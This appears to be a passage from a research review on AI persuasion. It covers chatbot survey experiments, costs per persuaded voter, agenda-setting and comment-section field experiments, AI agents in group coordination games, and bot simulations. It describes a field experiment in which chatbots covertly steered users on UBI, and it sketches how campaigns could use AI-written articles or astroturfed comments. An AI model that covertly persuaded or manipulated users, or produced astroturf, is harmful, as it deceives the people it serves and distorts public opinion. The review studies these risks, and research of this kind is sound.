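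Among people who already supported the chatbots' candidate, the American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada, the comparison between groups showed no clear effect on this measure. Stated intentions are weak evidence about turnout, since people often say they will vote and then do not.

### What remains after a month

Several of these studies measured the effect again after three to five weeks. The third column of the table gives persistence, the fraction of the immediate effect that remained.

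| What people had received | Time until follow-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversations about British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude conversation about benefits for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Three-minute video about the same subject | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Chatbot conversation about Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Conversation about social media with a familiar chatbot | 3 weeks | 60% |

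The American election figure comes from the journal referees' reports on an earlier draft of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues. The last row comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot praised social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it.

How much of the effect lasts depends partly on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues' treatments immediately raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state residents pay by about 13 percentage points. Support was still about 5 points higher after five weeks, so 38% of the effect remained, compared with 57% on their index of three questions. People may have drifted back across the midpoint of the scale while keeping part of the change.

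The video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, so there is no sign here that AI persuasion is unusually durable. All of these follow-ups took place within about a month of the conversation, so they cannot show whether the remaining effect would last until an election six months away.

### Why survey experiments overstate everyday effects

Participants in these experiments differ from ordinary readers in at least three ways. Researchers pay them, so they read messages they might otherwise scroll past. They usually see only one side, whereas a voter who reads an argument for a policy may soon see one against it. They also give their opinion within minutes, before they have time to forget the message or discuss it with anyone.

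Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could bias the result in either direction, because some people may have resisted and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The referees added that people who agree to a long conversation with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

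Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the effect of a video in their survey would be if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. If 40% of that remained after a month, as with GPT-4o's conversations, the lasting effect in a survey would be about 2.4 points. The experts' median discount would reduce this to about 0.3 points for each person who came across the message in daily life, and their lowest and highest answers would give 0.02 and 1.5 points. This rough calculation assumes that the effect of a static message lasts as well as that of a conversation, and that the experts' discount for video also applies to text.

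### Familiar chatbots and repeated exposure

Survey experiments could also understate the effect of AI. In daily life, people choose to use chatbots, often trust them and return to them many times, whereas a survey participant talks once to an unfamiliar one. A year of using a chatbot that slightly favors one side might change opinions more than a single forceful argument.

Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week field experiment partly to test this. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before any persuasion began, and many carried over their instructions and preferences from the AI they already used. The stealth persuasion that followed was still about a tenth as effective as one open conversation.

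The rarity of persuasive conversations explains part of the difference. The instruction to argue about UBI increased the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who had a persuasive conversation because of it, its average effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations. That is twice the figure for the whole group but less than a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation.

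The stealth messages were also shorter. Passages that mentioned UBI had a median total of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effects also had more time to fade before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity for a stealth conversation in the last 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14 standard deviations. Those people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that timing mattered.

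A weak model is an unlikely explanation, because Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were both very persuasive in a separate survey experiment about UBI. They also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) for the finding that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

There was no sign that the effect built up. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. The researchers also used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the two groups' opinions moved by about the same amount.

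That comparison covers only a narrow range of exposure. Two short mentions in eight weeks are very different from a news feed in which a third of the posts argue for the same side every day. The experiment provides good evidence about quiet steering by a chatbot, but little evidence about how opinions respond to a large share of one-sided text.

The effect may have been slightly larger among people who trusted the platform beforehand (an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, versus 0.021 among the others), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

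More forceful persuasion would probably drive some users away. Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less convincing when people think it is biased.

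A chatbot has more opportunity to influence people in conversations they start themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.8% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. Political conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but there are so many users that these conversations could still number in the millions. The people who start them probably follow politics closely and have firmer views than most.

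### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade voters at a cost of $48 to $74 for each additional person who still supported the immigration policy about a month later, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. They assumed that both methods had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in a survey, or one person in 20.

They tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot:

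| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Recruitment through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues' comparison depends on the assumption that an advertisement would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their survey, the lowest of the experts' answers, while a chatbot would keep its full effect. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot, and they found that people recruited through Meta engaged with the chatbot less than survey participants did.

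With the experts' median discount of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The same discount would raise the chatbot's cost to about $340 to $530. Nobody has measured the right discount for a chatbot conversation that someone chose to start, so it is unclear which method is cheaper.

Cheaper AI would hardly change these costs, because running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the rest was spent on finding people and getting them to take part. Even with the offer of a dollar, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

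## Field experiments that added articles and comments to public discussion

In a few experiments, researchers added a known amount of text to a real public discussion and recorded how people responded. In one, three extra news articles noticeably increased discussion of their topic on Twitter over a week. In another, two critical comments under a Facebook post made people more likely to react to the post. People wrote all of the added text, and neither of these two studies measured whether the people it reached in daily life changed their opinions.

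### Three extra articles and a week of tweets

News outlets tend to cover what their audience already cares about, so if coverage and discussion of immigration rise together, it is hard to know which caused the other. King, Schneer and White (2017) dealt with this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by randomising when articles appeared. Over nearly five years, they recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, many of them on the political left, such as The Nation and The Progressive.

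Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion.
2. Two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject within that area, and each prepared an article about it. They avoided breaking news, because the articles had to remain publishable for at least a week.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about the policy area.
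4. They tossed a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual about the subject.
5. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

King and colleagues ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. Anyone in the country could have seen the articles, so each week counted as one observation, however many people posted.

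On average, the outlets published 10.7 articles about the policy area in the chosen week and 7.7 in the comparison week. The three extra articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts over six days. The paper's headline figure, a 62.7% increase, is this total relative to the number of posts on a single average day. Relative to the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%. The daily increase was largest on the first day, at 19.4%, and had disappeared by the sixth.

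The number of different authors posting about the subject rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts did not come only from people who were already discussing it. Bots do not seem to explain the increase. King and colleagues checked 200 posts by hand and judged that bots had written 28 of them, at equal rates in both kinds of week.

Results varied widely around the average. In the median experiment, first-day discussion was only about 5% higher in the publication week than in the comparison week. In the experiment with the largest increase it was about ten times as high, and in at least a quarter of the experiments it was lower. Some of this variation is chance, because unexpected news could break in either week. Still, someone who publishes three articles should expect a small response most of the time and occasionally a large one.

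The extra posts were also less closely linked to the articles than the headline figure suggests. Only about 570 of them were about the articles' specific subject. King and colleagues think the articles got people talking about the wider policy area, which is plausible but hard to check. The outlets' websites recorded about 27,000 extra page views, or two for every extra post. This is probably an undercount, but most readers never post about what they read, so much of the discussion must have spread on Twitter itself.

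King and colleagues kept adding experiments until their results were statistically significant, which can produce false positives. To check how often this would happen, they simulated 10,000 datasets with no true effect. For their main test, which combined posts about the policy area and the specific subject, adding experiments in this way gave a false positive less than 5% of the time.

### A change in who speaks

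Among Twitter posts that took a side, the articles also raised the share agreeing with them by about 2.3 percentage points. This result is less certain than the rise in volume because it is statistically significant only when five or six days are analysed together.

King and colleagues stress that the shift need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a policy normally post about it. If an article prompts another seven supporters and two opponents to post, the supporters' share rises from 50% to 52.3% without any change in beliefs. The 2016 bots seem to have had a similar effect, prompting tweets mostly from people who already agreed with them.

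Even if private opinion had moved by the full 2.3 points, ordinary polls would probably have missed it. Reliably detecting a change of that size on a yes/no question takes two polls of about 7,400 people each.

King and colleagues did not count all the articles that Americans published or read about each policy area, so the experimental articles' share of production or exposure is unknown. Three articles from small outlets must have been a tiny fraction of the national total. Their effect shows that a small share of text can influence what people discuss, at least in a quiet week and when outlets that already have readers publish it.

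### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which issues people think about, rather than what they think about them. It can change collective opinion even if nobody changes their view on any issue. Suppose a voter rates a president's economic record at 7 out of 10 and immigration record at 3. If the voter gives the two equal weight, the overall rating is 5. If weeks of articles about immigration raise its weight to 70%, the overall rating falls to 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2. Polls would show this as a drop in the president's rating, with no change in views on immigration policy.

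This makes agenda-setting attractive to a campaign that cannot win an argument. It could have a language model write accurate, neutral-sounding articles about the issue that hurts its opponent most. Fact-checkers would find nothing to correct, and a count of articles for and against a policy would show no imbalance.

King and colleagues measured only the first part of this process, the rise in discussion. They did not ask people which issues mattered most to them or whom they supported. The effect on discussion faded within a week, so keeping an issue prominent until an election would take repeated publication.

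The effects found in these experiments would not grow in proportion to the volume of AI-generated text. If three articles raise discussion by 10%, 300 articles will not raise it by 1,000%, because people have limited time to read and post. Competing campaigns also cannot all increase attention to their own issues at once.

The size of an outlet's audience probably matters more than the number of articles. King and colleagues describe a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, published when little else was happening in that policy area. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day. This was a single case without randomisation, but it is consistent with what happened at DC Weekly, where thousands of routine AI rewrites attracted little attention.

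### Two comments under a Facebook post

A comment appears below something people are already reading, so its author does not need to attract an audience. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested the effect of comments on posts for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first advertised posts to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect real comments. In March and April 2025, they advertised a set of identical posts about pollution in Black neighbourhoods to 1.05 million other users.

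Donati and Song randomly divided these users into four groups. One group saw the post without comments. The others could read two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software hid any new comments immediately, so later users could see only the original two. Facebook showed the number of comments below the post, but users had to click to read them.

| Responses per 100,000 users | No comments | Two supportive | One of each | Two opposing |
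|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded the post | 254 | +49 | +49 | +48 |
| Reactions, comments and shares | 20 | −3 | +2 | +9 |
| Clicked the link to the organisation | 228 | +3 | +12 | +34 |

All three kinds of comment section led more users to expand the post, and by nearly the same amount, which makes sense because users could not read the comments until they had clicked. Only the opposing comments clearly increased the other responses, raising reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%.

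The 43% increase was from a very low level. The group with opposing comments had about 265,000 people, so an extra 9 responses per 100,000 comes to roughly 24 more reactions, comments and shares. There were also about 90 extra link clicks. The difference between opposing and supportive comments remained statistically significant under a stricter test, but some of the comparisons with the no-comment group became less certain.

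Most of the extra reactions and comments supported the post. The opposing comments may have prompted people who agreed with Color of Change to defend it. Judged by engagement alone, those comments would appear to have helped the organisation.

Two comments are very little text, but they were the only comments users could read. When a supportive comment replaced one of the opposing ones, there was no longer a statistically significant increase in reactions or link clicks. A few comments may therefore have the most effect where no other comments oppose them.

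### How the comments affected attitudes and donations

Donati and Song ran a separate survey experiment with 3,868 Americans because Facebook's data could not show what users thought. Each participant saw three posts about racial justice, with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments under each.

Participants who saw opposing comments expressed less progressive attitudes than those who saw none, by 0.12 standard deviations. That is about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Each participant also had a chance of winning $100 and could promise part of it to Color of Change. Among those who saw no comments, 73% promised something. Opposing comments lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points, a relative fall of 7.2%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

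One possible reason for this asymmetry is that a supportive comment mostly repeats the post, while an opposing one adds something new. If so, a campaign's AI-written comments might do more to weaken support for someone else's message than to build support for its own. But every post in the study was progressive, so Donati and Song could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative views. Comments opposing a conservative post might work differently.

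The survey probably overstates the effect the same comments would have on Facebook. Its participants saw the comments automatically and spent about 25 seconds longer on the posts as a result. On Facebook, only about 0.3% of users expanded the post. If those users' attitudes moved by 3.6 points and nobody else's did, the average across everyone who saw the post would move by about 0.01 points.

That figure may be too low for ordinary discussions. People probably open the comments on an advertisement less often than those on a friend's post or a news story, and Reddit shows comments without an extra click. In the survey, 86% of participants said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. Even so, the difference between the two settings is too large to use the survey result as an estimate of the effect on Facebook users.

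### A false impression of the majority

People seldom know what most others think about an issue, so they may infer it from the opinions they see. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) describe how websites, fake accounts and bots can exploit this by making an opinion look more popular than it is, a practice they call astroturfing. Readers may adopt that opinion because they assume so many people have good reasons for it, or because they want to fit in. Those who feel outnumbered may also stop speaking up, which researchers call the spiral of silence.

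Comment sections can mislead even when every comment is genuine. In Donati and Song's first campaign, every 1,000 people reached in strongly Republican areas produced about 75 one-click reactions, roughly 70 of them supportive, and about 13 comments, only 3 of them supportive. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the audience much more hostile than the reactions suggested. The people who reacted were not a representative sample either, but the contrast shows how far a few commenters can differ from the rest of an audience.

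Changing such a comment section would take little text. The posts in that campaign received an average of about ten direct comments each, so ten fake ones would have made up half of the section while adding almost nothing to the total text on Facebook. An operator could therefore produce a small share of the platform's text but a large share of what people read in those comments.

An experiment summarised in the University of Passau's *New article published* found that just a few astroturfing comments can bias readers' perception of public opinion. It also tested three ways of preparing readers for such comments, but only one protected them, and only for a short time.

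The evidence that a false majority then changes people's own views is weaker. Donati and Song asked participants to guess how many others in the survey agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality, and paid them for accuracy. After reading opposing comments, Democrats thought progressive views were less common. The change was smaller and not statistically significant among Republicans, and absent among independents. Yet the comments reduced donations among both Democrats and Republicans, so a changed impression of the majority cannot fully explain the drop. The comments may also have persuaded people directly or made them doubt the organisation.

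### Comments that reversed a ranking

*An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (Szymanski, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether anonymous comments could make a less popular choice overtake the most popular one. It was an online survey rather than a field experiment. In 2022, American participants chose which of four descriptions best matched each of ten inkblots and wrote a comment explaining each choice. Some weeks later, 242 of them judged the same inkblots again.

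About a quarter of the participants saw five comments favouring the description that had come second in the first round, with a note calling it one of the popular choices. Their odds of choosing it were 4.3 times those of a group that saw no comments. For seven of the ten inkblots, the second choice overtook the first. Comments favouring the description that had come first raised the odds of choosing it by a factor of 2.4.

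A reversed ranking is little evidence of the size of the shift behind it, which may be small. Each group had about 60 people, so if 22 of them chose one description and 18 another, only three would have to switch from the first to the second to reverse the order. A small number of voters can also decide an election, though.

Szymanski and colleagues chose inkblots because people have no political loyalty to them. That also limits what the result implies for politics, where friends and parties often care what a person thinks. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it, which fits evidence from campaigns that persuasion works better on unfamiliar ballot measures than on well-known candidates.

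The design also mixes two kinds of influence, because participants read both detailed comments that the researchers had picked for their quality and a note that the choice was popular. They may have changed their answers because the comments helped them see a bat in the inkblot, or because they wanted to agree with others.

### From human text to AI text

Language models can write comments and short articles that resemble the ones in these experiments, so the results could apply to AI-generated text if readers respond to it in the same way. But more discussion, or even a change in factual beliefs, does not always change political attitudes.

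Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with the large German news site Focus Online to show volunteers a version of its homepage containing either a true story or a false one. Of those who read the true story that crime had fallen, 68.5% later answered correctly, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt in their neighbourhood or on support for facial recognition in public places. Experiments on the economy, energy and gender equality gave similar results.

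This is good evidence that changing a factual belief does not automatically change a political view. It is weaker evidence that news cannot change political views, because participants saw one short item that was only loosely related to the policy questions. A year of false crime stories could have a different effect.

The study also shows that polls about facts might detect the influence of AI-generated text sooner than polls about policies. The 33-point difference on crime was far larger than most persuasion effects, but it was between people who had read opposite claims. The effect of reading the false story rather than no story would probably be smaller.

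Articles from an unknown source still influenced readers. When the same crime stories appeared as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, a site that Anand and colleagues had invented, the difference was still 23.7 points. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that people avoid unfamiliar outlets, but that those who read them are influenced about as much as by established ones. An AI-run news site would therefore have more trouble attracting readers than convincing them.

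People may be more wary of text they suspect is automated. Participants in the three main experiments were not told that a program might have written what they read. Suspicion would probably weaken the effect of a false majority more than it would weaken agenda-setting. A comment is evidence of public opinion only if a person wrote it, whereas an article about immigration can make readers think about immigration whoever wrote it.

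Suspicion could also reduce the influence of real people. If readers assume that half of all comments come from bots and cannot tell which half, they may discount every comment, which would make both fake comments and genuine criticism less persuasive.

AI would also make King and colleagues' experiment harder to repeat. They could treat a rise in Twitter posts as a sign that more people were talking, because bots wrote only about one in seven posts and were equally active in treatment and control weeks. If AI accounts now respond to news articles as readily as people do, the number of posts could rise by 10% without more people joining the discussion.

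## Experiments with groups of people and AI agents

In a laboratory game, researchers can set the exact share of AI agents, which are language models that take part as if they were members of the group. When researchers add articles or comments to a real discussion, they cannot control what else people read. In the best-known tipping-point experiment, which used no AI, a committed minority of about 25% could change the name a whole group used for a picture. In another team's experiment, agreement rose, fell and recovered as the AI share of the group increased. Neither game involved politics, and both paid players for agreeing with each other.

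### Overturning a group's choice of name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each player typed a name without seeing the partner's answer. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, and then they saw each other's answers. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

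At that point, players working for the researchers all began entering a different name, such as "Mary", and never changed it. The other players could not tell who they were. In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, it made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed player determined whether the new name caught on.

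The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the experiment shows only that the tipping point is between the two. The more precise figure comes from a model.

### Where the 25% comes from

In the model, each player remembers the names that recent partners used and enters the most common one. Centola and colleagues found that the model correctly predicted 80% of people's choices when players remembered about 12 encounters. In simulations of large groups with that memory length, the tipping point was 24.2%.

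The earlier formula for a seed, a = s + (1 − s)F(a), gives the same figure. Here s is the committed share, a is the share of all players using the new name, and F(a) is the chance that the new name is the more common one in a player's last 12 encounters, with a coin toss deciding ties. When a quarter of players use the new name, a typical player has met it in 3 of the last 12 encounters, but about 3% of players have met it often enough to switch. Their switching makes the name slightly more common, which leads others to switch. With a committed share of 25%, this continues until everyone uses the new name. With 24%, it stops when about 30% of all players use it, which is the committed minority plus about one in 13 of the others.

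The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If players remembered only four encounters, F(a) would be 3a² − 2a³, the curve in the earlier example, and a minority of one ninth would be enough. In simulations with a memory of 100 encounters, the minority had to reach 40%. Centola and colleagues expect a bias towards the old convention to raise the required share only marginally. But if players valued a match on the old name twice as much as a match on the new one, the tipping point under the formula would be about 43%.

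Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later work in which the threshold depended on features of the population and on how people met in groups. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the threshold also varies by model in groups made up entirely of AI agents. Some tip at 20%, others only at 30% or more, and some never tip.

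Political loyalty can also make groups harder to shift. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a coordination game around the 2020 American elections. They waited for each group to settle on a choice and then created pressure to switch to another. Some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan images, although the images made no difference to the payments. The groups with neutral labels switched rapidly. The same pressure worked much less well on the groups with partisan images, even though they had settled on their first choice quickly, according to *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*, an earlier version of the paper.

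### Varying the AI share from none to three quarters

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. The other members were students at Chinese universities. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can interpret images. All members saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. The students earned more for higher scores, and the agents had instructions to maximise theirs. The students knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

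The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between the members' descriptions in the final round.

| AI share | People | Agents | Agreement score | Difference from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | +4.3% |

At the lowest AI share, the three agents seemed to adapt to the people, though three is too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' initial wording more than the agents moved towards the people's. Chen and colleagues think agreement fell at intermediate AI shares because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. The group with three agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and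 "sit", while the group with 18 agents used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

The experiment had only one group for each share of AI agents. The reported significance tests compare members within these groups, so they cannot show how much two all-human groups would have differed by chance. If an influential player had happened to suggest "rabbit" early, that alone might have raised a group's agreement by 8%.

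The fall in agreement at one third is better supported, because Chen and colleagues ran two more groups with the same share and the same model, changing only the agents' instructions. Agreement in one did not differ significantly from the original 0.53, and in the other it was even lower.

The recovery at 75% partly reflects how the researchers measured agreement. With 18 agents in a group of 24, 55% of possible pairs are two agents and only 5% are two people, so the score could be high mainly because the agents agreed with each other. The six people did move towards the agents' wording, but a sample of six is weak evidence of how a human minority behaves.

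### Why the agents' wording spread

Chen and colleagues report that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words, but that figure is adjusted for group size. The researchers took the words still in use in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used them in the first three rounds after they appeared. They then divided each side's count by its share of the group, so 50% would mean equal influence per member. A score of 60.7% means that the average agent used these words in those early rounds about one and a half times as often as the average person did. The agents' unadjusted share of the early uses would be roughly 44%, still well above their one-third share of the group.

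A similar score for ideas, which groups descriptions by meaning rather than exact words, was only about 36% at the same AI share. The average person therefore still had more influence than the average agent on whether the group saw an animal or a set of triangles. When agents made up 75% of the group, their score for ideas reached 100%.

The agents were influential for two reasons. They all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted, and their descriptions also changed less from round to round. A person who met several agents would see nearly the same sentence each time, while the human partners all wrote something different. This made matching the agents the easiest way to earn money.

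Results from changing the agents' instructions support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick to their own descriptions, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, that ratio fell by 43% and agreement did not change significantly. An operator who wants to control what a group agrees on may therefore have to accept less agreement.

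When one third of the group were agents running on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, agreement was 0.73, about the same as without AI, compared with 0.53 for the same share of agents on the larger model. The smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent, so people mostly converged with each other. Because the effect of the same AI share depended so much on the model, the percentages may not apply to newer models, which are far more capable than either of these. Newer models might hold a position more consistently, or they might adapt to people better.

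### People's resistance to partners they took for AI

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges. For each, they guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was about 0.46 points lower when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the partner's description was to their own and to the group's.

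Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. People could have labelled a partner as AI because they disliked a stiff, geometric description.

In the group with 75% agents, the gap reversed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as people conforming under pressure, since descriptions close to the group's norm were more attractive and the agents increasingly set that norm. But this compares different people in different groups, so it does not show that anyone's resistance weakened over time. The six people in that group were also less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with three agents. They seem to have used the agents' wording because it was rewarded, without liking it, so an anonymous survey might have detected little of the change.

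### A network discussing red meat

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, which is a real question with evidence on it. They set up a grid of 25 positions and filled half of it with statements answering yes and half with statements answering no. A participant at each position read the statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. A new participant then took over the position, and the process continued for eight rounds.

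The researchers had a language model code each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral). Polarisation was the variance of these codes, which is close to 1 when the network is evenly split between yes and no, and 0 when all statements have the same code. Polarisation ended at 0.45 in an all-human network and 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok, xAI's chatbot model.

They ran each of these two networks only once, but ran the all-AI version 21 times with the same instructions. The all-AI runs ended at 0.36 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If human and mixed networks vary as much, two runs of the same network would differ by 0.25 or more about half the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that adding AI reduces polarisation.

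A network's average opinion can also shift as it becomes less polarised. Statements answering no disappeared from the mixed network, so its final variance of 0.20 implies that either 7 or 18 of the 25 statements answered yes and the rest were neutral. If the network started with 14 statements for yes and 11 for no, its average moved towards yes, from 0.12 to either 0.28 or 0.72.

Participants were also predicting what the group would accept, which may differ from what they believed. The instruction made a large difference to AI agents. When Gaubert and colleagues instead asked agents in all-AI networks for their own opinions, final polarisation averaged 0.57 rather than 0.36.

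### Discussion without a reward for agreeing

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) found that students expressed a wider range of ideas in online discussions that included AI agents. In the study, 221 students discussed a non-political topic in nine threads over four days, some with AI agents and some without. The average similarity between students' comments, excluding the agents', was 0.40 in threads without AI and about 0.30 in threads with it. One likely reason is that the agents replied to people whom others had ignored. The share of participants who received no reply was 63% without AI and between 21% and 27% with it.

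Nine threads are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the contrast with the tangram game makes sense, because these students had no reason to match anyone's wording. In a related simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues, AI agents wrote comments that were much more alike than those of real people. A discussion can therefore contain a lot of uniform AI text while what people write in it becomes more varied.

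### Political questions

No published experiment seems to have varied the AI share of a group while its members discussed a political question. The naming and tangram games are a poor substitute, because players started with no convictions about the answer and lost money by disagreeing. Once enough partners say "Mary", a player makes more money by saying it too, whereas a voter who opposes a tax gains nothing by telling a pollster that they support it, however many other people do.

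The games may be more informative about political language, since people need shared words to discuss a policy. If AI wrote a third of the text about a new tax, the name it used could become the usual one without anyone changing their view of the tax. But supporters and opponents often prefer different names, and the experiment with partisan images suggests that partisan loyalties make a group harder to influence.

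The 25% figure also doesn't mean that AI text will tip public opinion once it makes up a quarter of what people read. Centola's minority all pushed the same alternative and never gave way, and everyone met them about equally often because partners were assigned at random. AI text mostly doesn't push people in one direction, and one-sided campaigns can reach people extremely unevenly, as the Russian posts of 2016 did.

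In several experiments, one person discussed policy or other questions with a group of AI agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people changed their policy preferences after talking with four agents about AI policy. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) varied the number of agents, and 18% of participants reported some change of opinion with one agent, 29% with three and 37% with five. These percentages represent only 5, 9 and 10 people, so the increase in reported changes could be due to chance. However, the researchers also measured larger opinion changes with several agents than with one.

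*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing political opinion. In the experiment, 127 British and American participants each talked with three GPT-4o agents, once about a factual claim and once about a question of values, such as a policy preference. For some participants, all three agents argued against their view throughout. For others, only one agent did, or one did at first and the other two joined it later.

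Participants' opinions on factual claims changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them. On questions of values, opinions changed less and the differences between the groups were less consistent. Agreement among AI accounts may therefore change people's factual beliefs more than their policy preferences, as in the German experiment with crime stories.

Some participants became more convinced of their original view. Lee and Lee found that when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. The consistency that made agents influential in the tangram game could therefore make them less persuasive in a political argument, at least when readers notice it.

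## Computer models of bots in a social network

The groups in these experiments had about 30 members at most. A computer can simulate thousands of people and any number of bots, but a researcher must first choose the rules for how people react. In the best-known simulation, bots that made up 2 to 4% of a network raised their side's chance of winning a public argument from one half to about two thirds. The simulated people could speak or stay silent but could not change their minds, so a private survey of them would have found no shift in opinion.

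In other models, opinions can change, and the results depend mostly on how many people the researcher assumes will never change their minds. None of these models' bot thresholds comes from data on how real people's opinions respond to bots.

### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence in the 1970s. *The dynamics of opinion expression* (Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch, 2019) explains that she thought people fear isolation and constantly monitor the opinions around them, mostly without noticing. People speak less when they believe they are in the minority and more when they believe they are in the majority. Each person who goes quiet makes their side look smaller, which silences more of its supporters.

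Suppose 50 of 100 employees support a strike and 50 oppose it, but only 30 supporters and 20 opponents speak at the first meeting. Someone counting speakers would conclude that 60% are in favour. If ten of the opponents who spoke stay quiet at the next meeting, apparent support rises to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Gaisbauer and colleagues modeled this as a game. People speak if the share of their contacts who openly agree with them exceeds the share who openly disagree by more than a set margin, which represents the drawbacks of speaking. With a margin of 10 percentage points, both camps can keep talking only if each person's own side makes up more than 55% of their contacts. If one camp is silent, the other can keep talking if it makes up more than 10% of its members' contacts.

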